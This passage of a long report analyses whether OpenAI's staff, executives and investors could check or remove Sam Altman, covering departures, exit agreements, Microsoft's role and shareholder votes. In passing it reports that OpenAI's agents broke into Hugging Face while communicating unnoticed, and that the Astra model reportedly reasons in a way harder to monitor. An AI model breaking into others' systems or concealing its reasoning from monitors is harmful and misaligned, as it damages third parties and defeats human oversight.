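Almost every influential group was on the employees' side in 2023. Senior managers signed the letter, investors were working for the same result, and Microsoft was holding jobs open for the staff. A revolt against Altman would start without most of this support. The managers work for him, and investors who have bought shares in a company identified with him would probably want the revolt to fail. Employees would also be putting their own shares at risk, whereas in 2023 they were protecting them.

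Rebecca Kolins Givan, who studies labour relations at Rutgers University, told Hood and colleagues that it is unusual for workers to organise in support of their boss. She also cited Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain where employees and customers protested for weeks in 2014 until the ousted president got his job back. In both cases the workers could rally around one familiar person and one simple demand. Employees who wanted Altman gone would first have to agree on a replacement.

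The staff could still matter a great deal if the board acted first. In 2023, 97% of the workforce opposed the directors. If only 40% had, the directors would have had a painful few months but probably kept their decision. To remove Altman, a future board therefore needs enough employees, especially in research, to keep working, but it doesn't need them to demand his removal.

Employees can also help the board by giving it information. Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to two or so directors. By his account, the board then pressed management about security, and he received a formal warning from HR. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. If his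 account is right, the memo led the directors to act, but his punishment would have discouraged other employees from reporting concerns.

### What later protests achieved

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. Thirteen people signed, including four current OpenAI employees, all of them anonymous. Seven months earlier, more than 700 of their colleagues had signed a letter supporting Altman.

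The protection they wanted came mainly from legislators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger. It also requires developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. This helps OpenAI's board by giving it information that does not depend on what Altman chooses to tell them, but only if employees trust the channel's anonymity enough to use it.

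Former employees have been bolder. In April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Less than two weeks later, Fortune reported, former staff joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in an open letter against the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The letter helped make the case against the plan, but the attorneys general probably did more to make OpenAI drop it that May.

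Military work has produced smaller protests. In December 2024 some employees objected on internal forums when OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones, but the partnership went ahead. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI, most of them at Google, signed an open letter urging their companies to hold to the same limits.

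OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon at about the same time. Altman soon admitted that it had been rushed, and the company kept the contract but added explicit wording against domestic surveillance. The staff can claim part of the credit for the change, but customers and the press were also criticising the deal.

OpenAI endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which concerned the speed of AI development. Altman therefore had no need to resist the letter, so it is a poor test of what the staff can force on him. OpenAI paused some of its training the following month, but it cited security concerns, not the letter. The endorsement may still help employees, who can now hold management to its public position.

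The staff did not threaten to leave together in any of these cases, as they had in 2023, when that threat was decisive. The later protesters, usually few in number, asked for changes in policy. When OpenAI did make changes, officials or the public were also pressing for them.

### A larger and richer workforce

OpenAI now has several thousand employees, so most joined after the revolt and chose to work for a company that Altman clearly led. Many work in sales, support and other jobs found at any large software business. Getting 97% of them to sign a letter in a day would be harder now. But a few hundred researchers and engineers who build the models could still do serious damage by leaving, and rivals would hire them immediately.

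The tender offer that the crisis had threatened went ahead after Altman's return, and in October 2025 current and former employees sold $6.6bn of shares at a valuation of $500bn. Employees who have already made several million dollars from selling shares can afford to resign on principle, which few could do in November 2023.

Employees who kept their shares have more to lose. Ortutay and O'Brien put OpenAI's value at $852bn in May 2026, about ten times the valuation in the 2023 tender offer. The employee who kept $500,000 of units would then have held nearly $5m, or somewhat less after dilution by newly issued shares. If she credits Altman's leadership with much of that gain, she has a strong reason to want him to stay, whatever she thinks of his candour.

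A stock market listing would make her money less dependent on Altman. Once the usual ban on early sales had expired, she could sell her shares whenever she liked, without waiting for him or anyone else to arrange a buyer. She could sell on the morning the board dismissed him, and if thousands of colleagues did the same, the falling price would put pressure on the directors.

Automation may matter more than any of this. The staff won in 2023 because the board could not run OpenAI without them. If the company automates AI research within 18 months, as it has predicted it might, the researchers' threat to leave will lose much of its force, whether they want to protect a chief executive or remove one.

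## Senior leaders who disagreed, and what happened to them

OpenAI's outside directors work part-time and rely mostly on papers that management prepares. To learn what those papers leave out, they need someone who works with Sam Altman every day and is willing to talk. That is usually a senior executive, since few junior employees know what Altman tells his executives. But Altman can dismiss these executives, so one who reports on him risks her job, and if she leaves, the directors lose their source.

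Ortutay and O'Brien report that Helen Toner testified that a starting point for the 2023 dismissal was when Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, confided some of his concerns to the board. The outside directors already had complaints, mostly about what Altman had kept from them, but Sutskever could tell them how Altman treated the people who ran the company.

### How the evidence reached the board

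Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman, which came after several directors left in quick succession. He then spoke to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever responded with the 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He believed the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a second memo, critical of Greg Brockman. The two had been close allies, and Sutskever had conducted Brockman's wedding at OpenAI's offices in 2019, according to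 the Czech news site CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není*.

Mira Murati supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and many of the claims that went with them. She told him why Altman had left his previous job running the startup investor Y Combinator, which she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He told OpenAI's lawyer that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo, because he fully believed Murati. He did suggest that the directors talk to others, including the research leader Bob McGrew, but he didn't know whether they had.

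The directors were relying on one executive's records, arranged by Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone. Sutskever has since said that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. That is a fair criticism of his own memo, although the directors could also have investigated further themselves.

The memo's most serious example concerned the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, thought a model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo, needed a review. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review.

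Murati's own evidence is better because she was there. In a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, she said Altman had told her the legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the board. She checked with Kwon and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Toner's complaint about safety processes lacked a concrete example, and this is the closest anyone has come to giving one in public. It supports the claim that Altman misinformed a senior colleague about a safety procedure, but it doesn't show that the model skipped its review or was dangerous.

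Murati's aims are harder to make out. She testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and undermined her in her job, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Field concludes that her records mostly make her own story more confusing. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, which does not necessarily contradict her account. She may have talked about his removal without deciding that she wanted it, or she may have wanted the directors to rein him in without expecting them to dismiss him. Fortune (2024) relayed a *New York Times* report that the board had partly "seized upon" her criticism, which would fit the second explanation.

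Sutskever also lost control of events after the dismissal. By his account, the directors discussed a proposal that weekend for the rival laboratory Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about it, but the other directors were much more supportive. The idea was soon dropped because of practical obstacles. By Monday, both he and Murati had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return.

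An executive with similar evidence today would know how the 2023 removal ended. Under the reported two-thirds rule, she would also have to persuade more directors than Sutskever did, and any of them might tell Altman.

### What Sutskever and Leike said when they left

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. His statement contained no criticism, and he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Many outsiders inferred that he had lost either his standing or his faith in the company's approach to safety, because he had been largely out of public view since the failed dismissal. The next month he founded a company, Safe Superintelligence.

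In his 2025 deposition he said that he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. There is reason to doubt this, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he also stood by his accusation that Altman was a persistent liar, so he had little to gain by hiding a milder disagreement about safety. The failed dismissal must have made it harder for him to pursue a new vision at OpenAI, though he has not said so.

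Jan Leike left within hours of Sutskever and was much more direct about his reasons. The two had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. On 17 May Leike wrote on social media that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and had reached a breaking point. He said his team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

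Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never come close to receiving the 20% of computing power it was promised. Leike had somewhere to go, since he joined Anthropic less than two weeks after he resigned, but Altman didn't dispute his complaint, even though it was specific enough to dispute.

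Leike had not taken part in Altman's dismissal, and nothing public shows that he took his complaint about the shortage of computing power to the directors. They had chosen to keep Altman two months earlier, after a review found that safety concerns had not led to his dismissal, and they would have wanted to know about the shortage when they made that decision. The new board had safety-minded members by then, but a head of research who lost an argument over resources would naturally have taken it to the chief executive, who could settle it.

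### The agreements that kept leavers quiet

On the day Leike gave his reasons, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why so few former employees had done the same. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned.

The threat depended on two sets of documents. Those governing employees' stakes allowed the company to cancel a departing employee's vested units unless she signed a release. The exit documents contained that release, along with the promise not to criticise the company and a short deadline for signing. Even a former employee who kept her units could turn them into cash only through a tender offer, and the company had a say in who took part.

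Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. He had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would handle AGI responsibly, and wanted to be free to say so. Few people would give up that much money, so the fact that most earlier leavers didn't criticize OpenAI publicly is poor evidence that they were content.

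The day after Piper's article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the provision and carried Altman's signature. The signature shows that he approved a document containing the term, but it does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. He also benefited from the term in the year when former colleagues had the most to say about him.

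Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and removed the terms from its exit papers. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return. Senior executives are the leavers most likely to have negotiated such a mutual promise, so the exception could still cover some of the best-informed people. It is not publicly known whether it covers Sutskever or Murati. A court can compel testimony despite such an agreement, which is one reason the Musk trial produced so much that interviews had not.

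Publicity brought a quick reversal. No director is known to have objected to the terms before Piper wrote about them, though the terms affected what the board could learn. Executives still at OpenAI who had read their own paperwork would have known that they might lose their stakes as well as their jobs if they quarreled with Altman.

### Murati and the head of safety systems

Murati left on 25 September 2024, saying she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration". McGrew, by then chief research officer, and another research leader left the same day, and Altman said the three had decided independently and amicably. Fortune reported Murati's departure in the context of the company's plan to convert to a for-profit business. She has not given that plan, or safety, as her reason.

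Mira Murati explained more about her departure in her testimony than in her farewell. She said that Altman had turned colleagues against each other and that she had an "incredibly hard job" in a complex organisation. She had also documented her complaints for the board less than a year before she left. Some of this very likely influenced her decision. But she stayed for ten months after helping to bring Altman back, then raised money for her own AI company, as many people with her experience would have done. She probably left because of bad relations with Altman, but there is no good evidence that she left in protest over safety.

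OpenAI's head of safety systems, whose work included building the safeguards around its models, announced in July 2026 that they were leaving. The announcement came days before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the coalition Not For Private Gain lists it among the signs that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable. The coalition quotes no explanation from the departing head, and also says OpenAI has lost many of its safety specialists.

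The timing is only weak evidence for the coalition's inference. Staff had already traced a security alert to the agents in June, so the head of safety systems could have known that something was wrong. But senior people usually decide to leave weeks before they announce it, and the leaders who dealt with the outage of 4 July did not know that the agents were communicating. Unless the former head explains the decision, the inference remains a guess. The departure still mattered, because OpenAI went through its worst security incident while the person responsible for its safeguards was leaving.

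### Testing the ordinary explanation

OpenAI's defenders can say that people leave successful technology companies all the time. Experienced AI researchers can raise large sums to start their own companies, employees who have sold shares can afford to take time off, and a company that grows this quickly outgrows some of its managers. On this view, critics take the grievances of a few people who left and attribute them to everyone else who did.

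Dissent about safety doesn't explain the 2026 departures well. Lightcap resigned in August after eight years to start something new, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, followed two days later. Capital's *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting, lists Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, among those who had already left. CzechCrunch adds the heads of marketing and of the science division. Most of these people ran commercial or operational parts of the company rather than safety or research, and none is known to have left over safety.

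Of the four senior leaders discussed above (Sutskever, Leike, Murati and the head of safety systems), only Leike cited a disagreement about safety as the reason for leaving. So most people who left probably did so for ordinary reasons, including some whom critics count as dissenters. The exceptions are Leike and Kokotajlo, who both stated their reasons plainly, and Kokotajlo expected to lose a fortune for doing so.

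It can also be hard to tell a principled disagreement from a struggle for power. Sutskever's memo covered events from when Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a senior leader at OpenAI. Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair, but blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Amodei left and founded Anthropic with six other former OpenAI leaders, who have since presented the split as a disagreement over how to develop AI safely. A director who heard about it at the time could easily have seen it as a dispute over jobs.

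Dresser's case shows why announcements are a poor guide even to ordinary departures. She announced publicly that she was leaving, but Brockman had phoned her that month to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. She had been in the job for eight months, and the company had given her some of Lightcap's duties four months after she arrived. Nothing suggests that she had objected to anything on principle. But a polite announcement can hide a disagreement as well as a dismissal, and the directors are more likely than the public to find out which it was.

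An ordinary departure also leaves the board less informed. Murati and Sutskever could speak to directors with some authority because they had built the company's research, and Sutskever had a board seat. Their successors have had less time to gain that authority. Dresser's replacement, Dali Rajic, came to OpenAI through Josh Kushner, Capital reports. Kushner's firm, Thrive Capital, led the tender offer that Altman's dismissal endangered in 2023.

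### Brockman as a possible counterweight

Brockman is now the executive who could most easily refuse Altman. For years he was a star programmer without direct reports. By 2026 he was running two of OpenAI's most important divisions, products and computing infrastructure, with nearly 1,500 people under him, according to *OpenAI:s okända miljardär kliver fram* on the Swedish site Dagens PS, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*. A few weeks into the job he shut the separate app for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to free computing power for other things, although Sora was a major part of a licensing deal with Disney.

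Brockman's authority has grown as others have left. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on The Verge's reporting, describes Altman as still the chief executive but Brockman as the boss in daily operations. CzechCrunch goes further and describes the two men as more or less competing for control, though it names no decision on which they disagreed. Dresser's removal is consistent with either account. Brockman made the decision and Altman did not comment publicly, but Altman could have asked him to remove Dresser.

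Brockman has far more information about OpenAI than any outside director. He knows which models are in training and how much computing power each team gets, which Leike complained about. He also depends on Altman less than most executives do, because losing his job would barely affect how he lives. His stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30bn on paper, about 3.5% of a company valued at $852bn, and CzechCrunch cites a Forbes estimate that he is eight times as rich as Altman.

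However, the stake ties him to the company's value, so he would lose about $3bn on paper if a fight at the top cut OpenAI's valuation by a tenth. The stake gives him a reason to oppose Altman if he thinks Altman is damaging the company, but also a reason to avoid a delay or crisis that would upset investors before a stock market listing. His record suggests he is unlikely to oppose Altman. He resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, and he is not publicly known to have stopped anything Altman wanted since then.

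Brockman, OpenAI's president, may not be a counterweight to Altman on safety. The Information reported that he was pushing the company towards cybersecurity, and predicted "a Showdown Over AI Safety" in its headline. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its hacking ability. There is a reasonable case for selling such tools to defenders, who need them before attackers get something similar. But if Brockman is pressing for a faster move into the company's riskiest field, the restraint has to come from Altman or the board. Directors who hoped to use him against Altman might end up with a less cautious company.

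Brockman would matter most to the board if it tried to dismiss Altman. In 2023 the directors had no successor the staff would accept, and Brockman's resignation helped turn the staff against them. He could now take over the same day, and the people who run the products and data centres already report to him. If he refused and resigned again, the directors would face a crisis like that of 2023, with more of the company behind him. That gives him something close to a veto over Altman's removal, although he has no seat on either board, and no director can be sure in advance how he would use it.

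Employees have already made Brockman himself back down. In June 2026 Kwon, who had become chief strategy officer, previewed a company blog post on AI policy and politics for the staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) follows the dispute through internal Slack messages. The dispute was probably about Brockman's political donations. He and his wife had given tens of millions of dollars to groups supporting Donald Trump and AI-friendly politicians, which angered some employees. It is easier to persuade a president to change his position on politics than to give up a product, but the episode shows that he worries about the staff's opinion.

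### The other people who could object

Jakub Pachocki, who became chief scientist when Sutskever left, has publicly called for caution. In July 2025 he and some 40 researchers from several organisations published the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to consider how their design choices might stop people from checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

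Astra, which OpenAI released 14 months later, does worse in this respect than its predecessor. Not For Private Gain reports a rumour that the model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. If the rumour is true, OpenAI made the trade-off its chief scientist had warned about. He may have objected and lost, or he may have decided that other safeguards were good enough. The directors could ask him, since he is probably the best source in the company on this subject.

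According to Sutskever's memo, Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. But Pachocki was among the senior researchers who resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman. If he ever complained to the directors, he would be a credible witness, because nobody could say he had always wanted Altman gone.

Objecting is still risky for staff below senior leadership. OpenAI dismissed safety staff in autumn 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This suggests that the dismissals arose from a dispute over disclosure. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak confidential material, particularly about security weaknesses. But employees who see colleagues dismissed in a dispute about safety incidents will probably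 be more hesitant to take the next incident to a director, even if the law protects them.

The board could fairly easily reduce its dependence on executives brave enough to speak up. Its directors could meet the chief scientist and the head of safety systems several times a year without Altman or Brockman in the room, and interview every senior leader who resigns. Because the meetings would be routine, attending one would not mark an executive as a critic. They would also have let the directors hear Leike's concerns about computing power before he made them public. OpenAI has not said whether its directors do either.

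## What Microsoft and the other investors can do

OpenAI's investors have little formal power over Sam Altman, though they might seem better placed to oppose him than his executives are, because they don't work for him and he needs their money. They cannot appoint directors to OpenAI Group's board, and they would struggle to assemble the majority needed to remove one against the Foundation's wishes. But Microsoft and several venture capital firms helped force the old board to take Altman back in November 2023, when they had no votes.

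### How Microsoft helped to bring Altman back

Late on Sunday 19 November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. The company soon promised jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. The several hundred employees threatening to resign could now leave as a group and continue much the same work under the same leaders, instead of scattering among OpenAI's rivals. This made their threat far easier for the board to believe.

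Few other companies could have made the offer. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to use its models and the research behind them. If OpenAI had fallen apart, Microsoft could have kept selling products built on OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI had no similar fallback if it lost Microsoft's support. Semafor reported that weekend that Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10bn commitment, and that much of the commitment would come as computing rather than cash. Microsoft is not known to have threatened to withhold either, but the directors could see that a quarrel might put both at risk.

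Nadella said in interviews on the Monday that he was open to Altman working at either company, but that OpenAI's governance had to change. Either outcome suited Microsoft. If the board refused to reinstate Altman, Microsoft would gain many of the world's best AI researchers without buying OpenAI. His return would give OpenAI a chief executive Microsoft trusted and directors less likely to surprise it. Microsoft probably preferred his return, since hiring 700 people at once would have been expensive and might have led OpenAI's other investors to sue.

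Those other investors had less to threaten the board with. Reuters reported on the Monday, in an article that Not For Private Gain cites, that some were considering suing the directors. They would have had a poor case, because OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), an investor agreement dated seven months before the dismissal, opened with a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. The company could also reinvest all its cash without owing investors anything. Still, even a weak lawsuit can take part-time directors months of work, so the report may have added to the pressure.

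Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also had some say in who would oversee the company, which the 2019 structure had tried to prevent. Messages disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft show Microsoft executives discussing possible new directors with Altman during the talks. However, Microsoft did not get a vote on the new board, and Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

*Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes Altman's reinstatement to "investor-supplier Microsoft and an irreplaceable labor force". Microsoft and the staff needed each other, because Microsoft's offer to hire them would have had little effect if they had not wanted to follow Altman.

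Forcing Altman out would be much harder for Microsoft than helping him return was in 2023, when it only had to offer jobs to people who already wanted to leave. It would have to threaten to withhold money or computing from a company in which it owns a large stake, and the staff and other shareholders would probably blame Microsoft for the damage.

### What Microsoft has gained and given up since

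In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, saying that the new board had made significant progress. Competition regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain were examining its ties to OpenAI at the time, and their scrutiny was probably the stronger reason for leaving. OpenAI then stopped having investor observers and promised its main partners and investors regular briefings instead. Microsoft no longer sits in on board discussions and learns about OpenAI mostly from OpenAI's managers.

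Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group just after the recapitalization of October 2025, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The two companies also rewrote their contract, which had excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached. In theory, the directors could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable work by declaring that AGI had arrived. *Not For Private Gain* calls the loss of this exclusion regrettable. A panel of independent experts must now confirm any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

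The Foundation thus lost a threat it could have used in a dispute with its largest outside investor. It may not have lost much, because declaring AGI during one would have started an enormous lawsuit.

OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft in return. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud computing. In April 2026 the companies agreed to make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

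These changes would help a board that wanted to dismiss Altman today. In 2023 the directors had one supplier of computing, and its chief executive was talking to Altman by phone. A future board would have several suppliers, so no single one could stop OpenAI's work overnight. Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models under almost any chief executive. But it has more money at risk than in 2023, since its stake would be worth about $285bn at OpenAI's latest valuation. It would probably press the board to end any crisis quickly.

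### What shareholders can do with their votes

Shareholders can remove the Group's directors by a two-thirds vote, but Not For Private Gain, citing the Group's charter, explains that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three of the nine directors. They could use this vote to remove Altman from the board, but not to dismiss him as chief executive.

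Under this rule, it matters which shares have votes. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the charter authorises about 17.9bn common shares and 5.5bn preferred shares, in several series. Preferred shares usually vote as if converted into common stock. The agreement with the California Attorney General suggests that the Group's Class B common shares may also have some vote on directors, since it makes an exception for Class B shares issued in acquisitions that would be unnecessary if Class B shares never voted.

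The table assumes that every share has one vote and that the threshold counts all shares, as Delaware law normally does for removing directors. The first row uses the stakes reported in October 2025. The other rows reduce those stakes to account for new shares sold since then, assuming neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought or sold any shares. The last row shows the stakes after a hypothetical listing that sells $80bn of new shares at the same price.

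| Date | Foundation's stake | Microsoft's stake | Share of all non-Foundation votes needed to outvote the Foundation | Votes available without Foundation or Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | 27% | 90% | 47% |
| After the March 2026 funding round | 22% | 23% | 86% | 55% |
| If the late 2026 round reaches $20bn | 22% | 23% | 85% | 55% |
| After an $80bn listing | 21% | 21% | 84% | 58% |

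In October 2025, for example, the other shareholders together held 74% of the votes. They needed two thirds of all votes, which is about 90% of what they held. The estimate for March 2026 fits the coalition's own figure, since 22% of the $852bn valuation is about $190bn and Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200bn in September 2026. New shares for employees would lower both stakes a little further.

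The last column is always below two thirds, so Microsoft can block any attempt to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep, even if the two agree on nothing else. If Microsoft joined an attempt after the March 2026 round, the attempt would still need about 80% of the votes not held by Microsoft or the Foundation. That would take most of the large funds and a good part of the employees, many of whom rarely vote.

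The Foundation can remove a director without the shareholders, so their own right to remove one matters only when they disagree with the Foundation. Even then, the Foundation appoints the replacement, and the published terms do not require it to choose someone the shareholders like better.

The right could still protect Altman. Suppose six of the eight nonemployee directors, the minimum needed, were ready to dismiss him. If shareholders removed three of the six first, only three of the remaining five would favour dismissal, which is less than two thirds. The Foundation could fill the empty seats with people who also favoured dismissal, but that would take time, and the new directors would have to decide for themselves. In practice, directors who had made up their minds could vote long before shareholders did. The right is more likely to influence a hesitant director, who knows that angry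 shareholders might try to remove her afterwards.

Not For Private Gain raises the same concern, that investors could target directors who seemed too focused on the mission. It acknowledges that the Foundation's own shares and the one-third limit prevent the worst abuse. The directors who sit on both boards would help decide how the Foundation votes those shares, including in votes on their own seats.

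The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Those shares could restore some of the votes it has lost to new investors, but the price has only a little more than doubled since the recapitalization. The coalition warns that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

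### The leverage of money

Investors have changed OpenAI's structure without voting on it. When OpenAI raised $6.6bn in October 2024, the investors reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if it did not become a conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank led a round of up to $40bn, half of which depended on a restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

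*OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that the reorganization took 18 months of work by lawyers, bankers and two attorneys general, and freed OpenAI to go public and make deals with new partners. Altman wanted both as much as the investors did. A deadline with billions of dollars attached gave him an argument to use with hesitant directors and state officials, who might otherwise have asked for another year. The attorneys general did win concessions, but the funding conditions still pushed OpenAI towards weaker nonprofit control and strengthened Altman's position.

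OpenAI now depends on a few very large backers. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50bn, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30bn each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The valuations suggest that this $110bn was part of the $122bn round that closed in March, in which case three companies supplied 90% of it. Amazon said it would pay $15bn at first and the other $35bn only when certain conditions were met. Amazon also sells OpenAI cloud computing, and Nvidia makes most of the chips OpenAI uses.

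*Developments — Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls such backers "superstakeholders", its term for employees, suppliers and others who are not ordinary shareholders but have a large stake in a start-up's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the influence of profit-focused shareholders but left their missions exposed to superstakeholders, on whom AI companies depend unusually heavily. The theory fits the part that Microsoft and OpenAI's staff played in November 2023.

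The backers' power grows when OpenAI runs short of cash, as it did in late 2026. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish report that draws on The Information, says OpenAI was on course to use up $45bn of cash that year, about 80% more than it had predicted in February. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives third-quarter revenue of $10bn and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn, excluding $2.6bn of staff pay in shares.

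OpenAI set out that autumn to raise $30bn or more at a $1.4 trillion valuation. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that OpenAI had first hoped for $1.5 trillion. By early November it had received about $11bn at $1.25 trillion and expected up to $20bn in all. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg story, names the investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price among the first investors and attributes the smaller target to a fall in AI companies' share prices. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, puts the round at $15bn. At the rate OpenAI was using cash, $11bn would last about three months and $15bn about four.

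These investors refused OpenAI something it wanted, which the public record rarely shows its directors doing except on safety. The refusal may also have influenced management. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI would judge its success by "time-discounted revenue" rather than by the number of weekly users. The phrase presumably means that money expected soon counts for more than the same amount later. According to NTV, Brockman also wanted most projects to aim for results within about six months. He attributed the change to the scrutiny that a public company faces, not to the funding round. But OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had hardly grown since September, which gave managers good reason to please investors.

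Investors mostly press for growth, which makes them an unreliable check on safety. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quotes Brockman telling staff to accept pressures that make the business more disciplined but "resist those which get in the way of the mission". He also promised to "thread safety and security through everything we do". But delaying a model means losing sales. OpenAI was still reporting strong growth when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Another delay after a weak quarter would be harder to explain to investors deciding whether to provide the next $5bn.

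Investors have a financial reason to care about some risks. If OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems again, customers might leave, regulators might impose limits, and OpenAI might have to pay damages. Shareholders would bear part of each cost, so a sensible fund would want better safeguards after July's attack on Hugging Face. The incentive weakens when the harm falls mainly on outsiders, or when it is too large for any company to pay for, since an investor can lose at most what it put in.

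Investors also can't easily punish one person. A fund that distrusts Altman can decline to invest, but others may take its place, and it often can't sell its existing shares without the company's help. Amazon or Nvidia could do much more damage by slowing deliveries of computing power or chips, but they would lose a large customer and reduce the value of their own shares. None of them is publicly known to have asked for Altman's removal or to have tied funding to his behavior.

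### What a stock market listing would change

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a stock market listing. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that its rival Anthropic had disclosed a similar step a week earlier. Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). OpenAI has since delayed its plans. Press reports in December expected it to list in 2027, after Anthropic's listing in November 2026, but OpenAI had set no date. According to SmartAsset, OpenAI said in June that it might stay private longer because some strategic moves are easier for a private company.

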